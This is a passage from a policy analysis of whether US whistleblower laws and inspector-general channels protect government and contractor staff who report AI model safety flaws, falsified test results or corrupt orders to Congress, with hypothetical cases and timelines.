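| Delay | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days: the statutory passage of an urgent concern to Congress | 0.19 | 14 percent |
| 180 days: the gap between reports under section 705 | 1.6 | About 3 times |
| 257 days: the wait before the Gang of Eight saw the complaint about Gabbard | 2.3 | About 5 times |
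| 16 months: a reprisal claim before an external panel, with every deadline met | 4.4 | About 22 times |

METR found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. If the trend held, horizons would reach about 31 hours after 21 days and more than 130 hours after 257 days.

These figures describe progress across the field, mostly on software tasks. The missile-warning model would not improve while a complaint about it sat in a safe, and a model that can complete tasks five times as long is not necessarily five times as dangerous. But agencies are unlikely to keep the same model for long. NSPM-11 directs them to make the most advanced models available to national security staff "without delay", and to change their procurement processes to allow this.

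The researcher's evidence could therefore go out of date. After 257 days, the agency might truthfully tell the committees that it had retired the version she tested. She would then have to show that the replacement had the same flaw, possibly without access to it. The delay would matter less for the analyst and the programmers, because a false statement to Congress or a corrupt order remains a violation after the model is retired.

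The deployment date matters more to the researcher than the general trend. If she confirmed her intention to tell Congress on the day her managers made their decision, and her report reached Congress on the statutory schedule, the committees would have 21 days to act before the model went into use. If the report took 257 days, they would receive it 215 days after deployment.

The seven-day rule in section 306 of S. 4615 would preserve most of that time even if the inspector general did not find her complaint credible. She could receive that finding on the 14th day, give notice the same day that she plans to contact the committees, and approach them a week later without waiting for the DNI's direction. The total would again be about 21 days.

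### Whether the reporter can afford it

The researcher has already shown her results to her managers, so they could easily identify her from any complaint that included them. This would help her prove that they knew of her disclosure, but it would also let them retaliate quickly. Their most effective reprisal would be to take away her clearance, because no court would examine whether their security concern was genuine.

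The researcher could lose her evidence along with her access. An employee who reports a fraudulent invoice can tell an inspector general where it is, but her finding depends on a particular version of a model, the instructions given to it and the logs of 200 trials. If the agency replaced the model or deleted the logs, others might be unable to reproduce her result. She cannot lawfully take copies home, so she would need to ask the inspector general at the start to have the agency preserve the model and its records.

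The programmers have the strongest legal claim and perhaps the most to fear. They are accusing a deputy director, and an urgent concern would go to that official's boss before it reached Congress. Only two people know about the order, so leaving the programmers' names off the complaint would do little to hide them.

Staff at an AI company may also worry that their employer could lose business. NSPM-11 directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies whose conduct is repeatedly inconsistent with its policies. One policy is that no company should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A company that switched off such a system because it thought it was unsafe could therefore put its contract at risk.

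An employee's report to an inspector general does not disable anything, and the memorandum does not treat it as grounds for ending a contract. But a nervous executive might not see that distinction and press the employee to keep the matter inside the company. Since December 2022, the law has protected reports to responsible supervisors at an intelligence contractor, so the employee could start there, but she would then depend on her company to pass on news that might cost it money.

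### The case for optimism and the case against

An optimist can point out that the statutes use terms such as "mismanagement", "deficiency" and "danger", which do not depend on the technology involved, even though the drafters were not thinking about AI models. A false test result is the same offense whether it concerns a missile or an AI model. The intelligence committees have members and staff with clearances, and inspectors general can recruit specialists. Since 2022, agency lawyers have been unable to overrule an inspector general on what counts as an urgent concern.

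A sceptic would reply that broad wording helps little if the people applying it want a kind of proof that AI researchers seldom have. The most serious AI risks may be ones that have never happened, so there is no accident record from which to estimate their likelihood. The recent record is not encouraging either. The ICIG had found none of the seven urgent-concern complaints in its 2026 report to be both urgent and credible.

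Those seven complaints are poor evidence about AI, since their subjects are mostly unknown and some complainants were ineligible. *Standley* is better evidence for the sceptic, because it involved a technical expert, a nuclear danger and a discretionary decision by officials. But Standley argued about the loss of a sensor that the government had no duty to field. A researcher who has repeatedly tested a model that is about to go into service has more evidence than he had.

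The optimist is therefore probably right that the law covers the analyst's and the programmers' reports, while the sceptic is right about the engineer. The researcher's case depends largely on whether her agency had written down what a model must do to pass. Without such a standard, she has to persuade an inspector general that her managers' judgment was bad enough to count as mismanagement or that a disaster is likely enough to count as a specific danger. Under a reporting program like the one in the House draft, she would not have to show either, because a report of foreseeable harm would be enough.

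### If more AI research becomes secret

More people could come to need these channels. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to their findings.

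The NSA's request is understandable, because a method for breaking widely used codes could do great damage if it became public. The request does not show that the agency wants to classify AI research generally, but other AI work is also moving toward classification. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes plans for a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, which would help determine which models count as "covered frontier models". NSPM-11 also calls for a roadmap that includes high-security AI computing facilities and a national security test range.

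A researcher who finds a flaw in an ordinary commercial model can discuss it with colleagues elsewhere, who may repeat her tests within days. If the government classified the same work, she could discuss it only with people who had a clearance and a need-to-know. She might also lose the informal scrutiny that could have shown whether she was right before she made a complaint.

Most of these routes are for government employees, members of the armed forces and employees of contractors, so they may not cover people whose companies cooperate with an agency voluntarily. A company researcher on a small team that coordinates with the NSA might be in none of these groups if the company had agreed to a request but had no contract for the work. She could see secret findings and promise not to reveal them, yet have no clear right to take a warning to the intelligence committees. An agreement could name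 an inspector general to receive such warnings, but only a statute could give her the same protection against reprisal as an employee or contractor.
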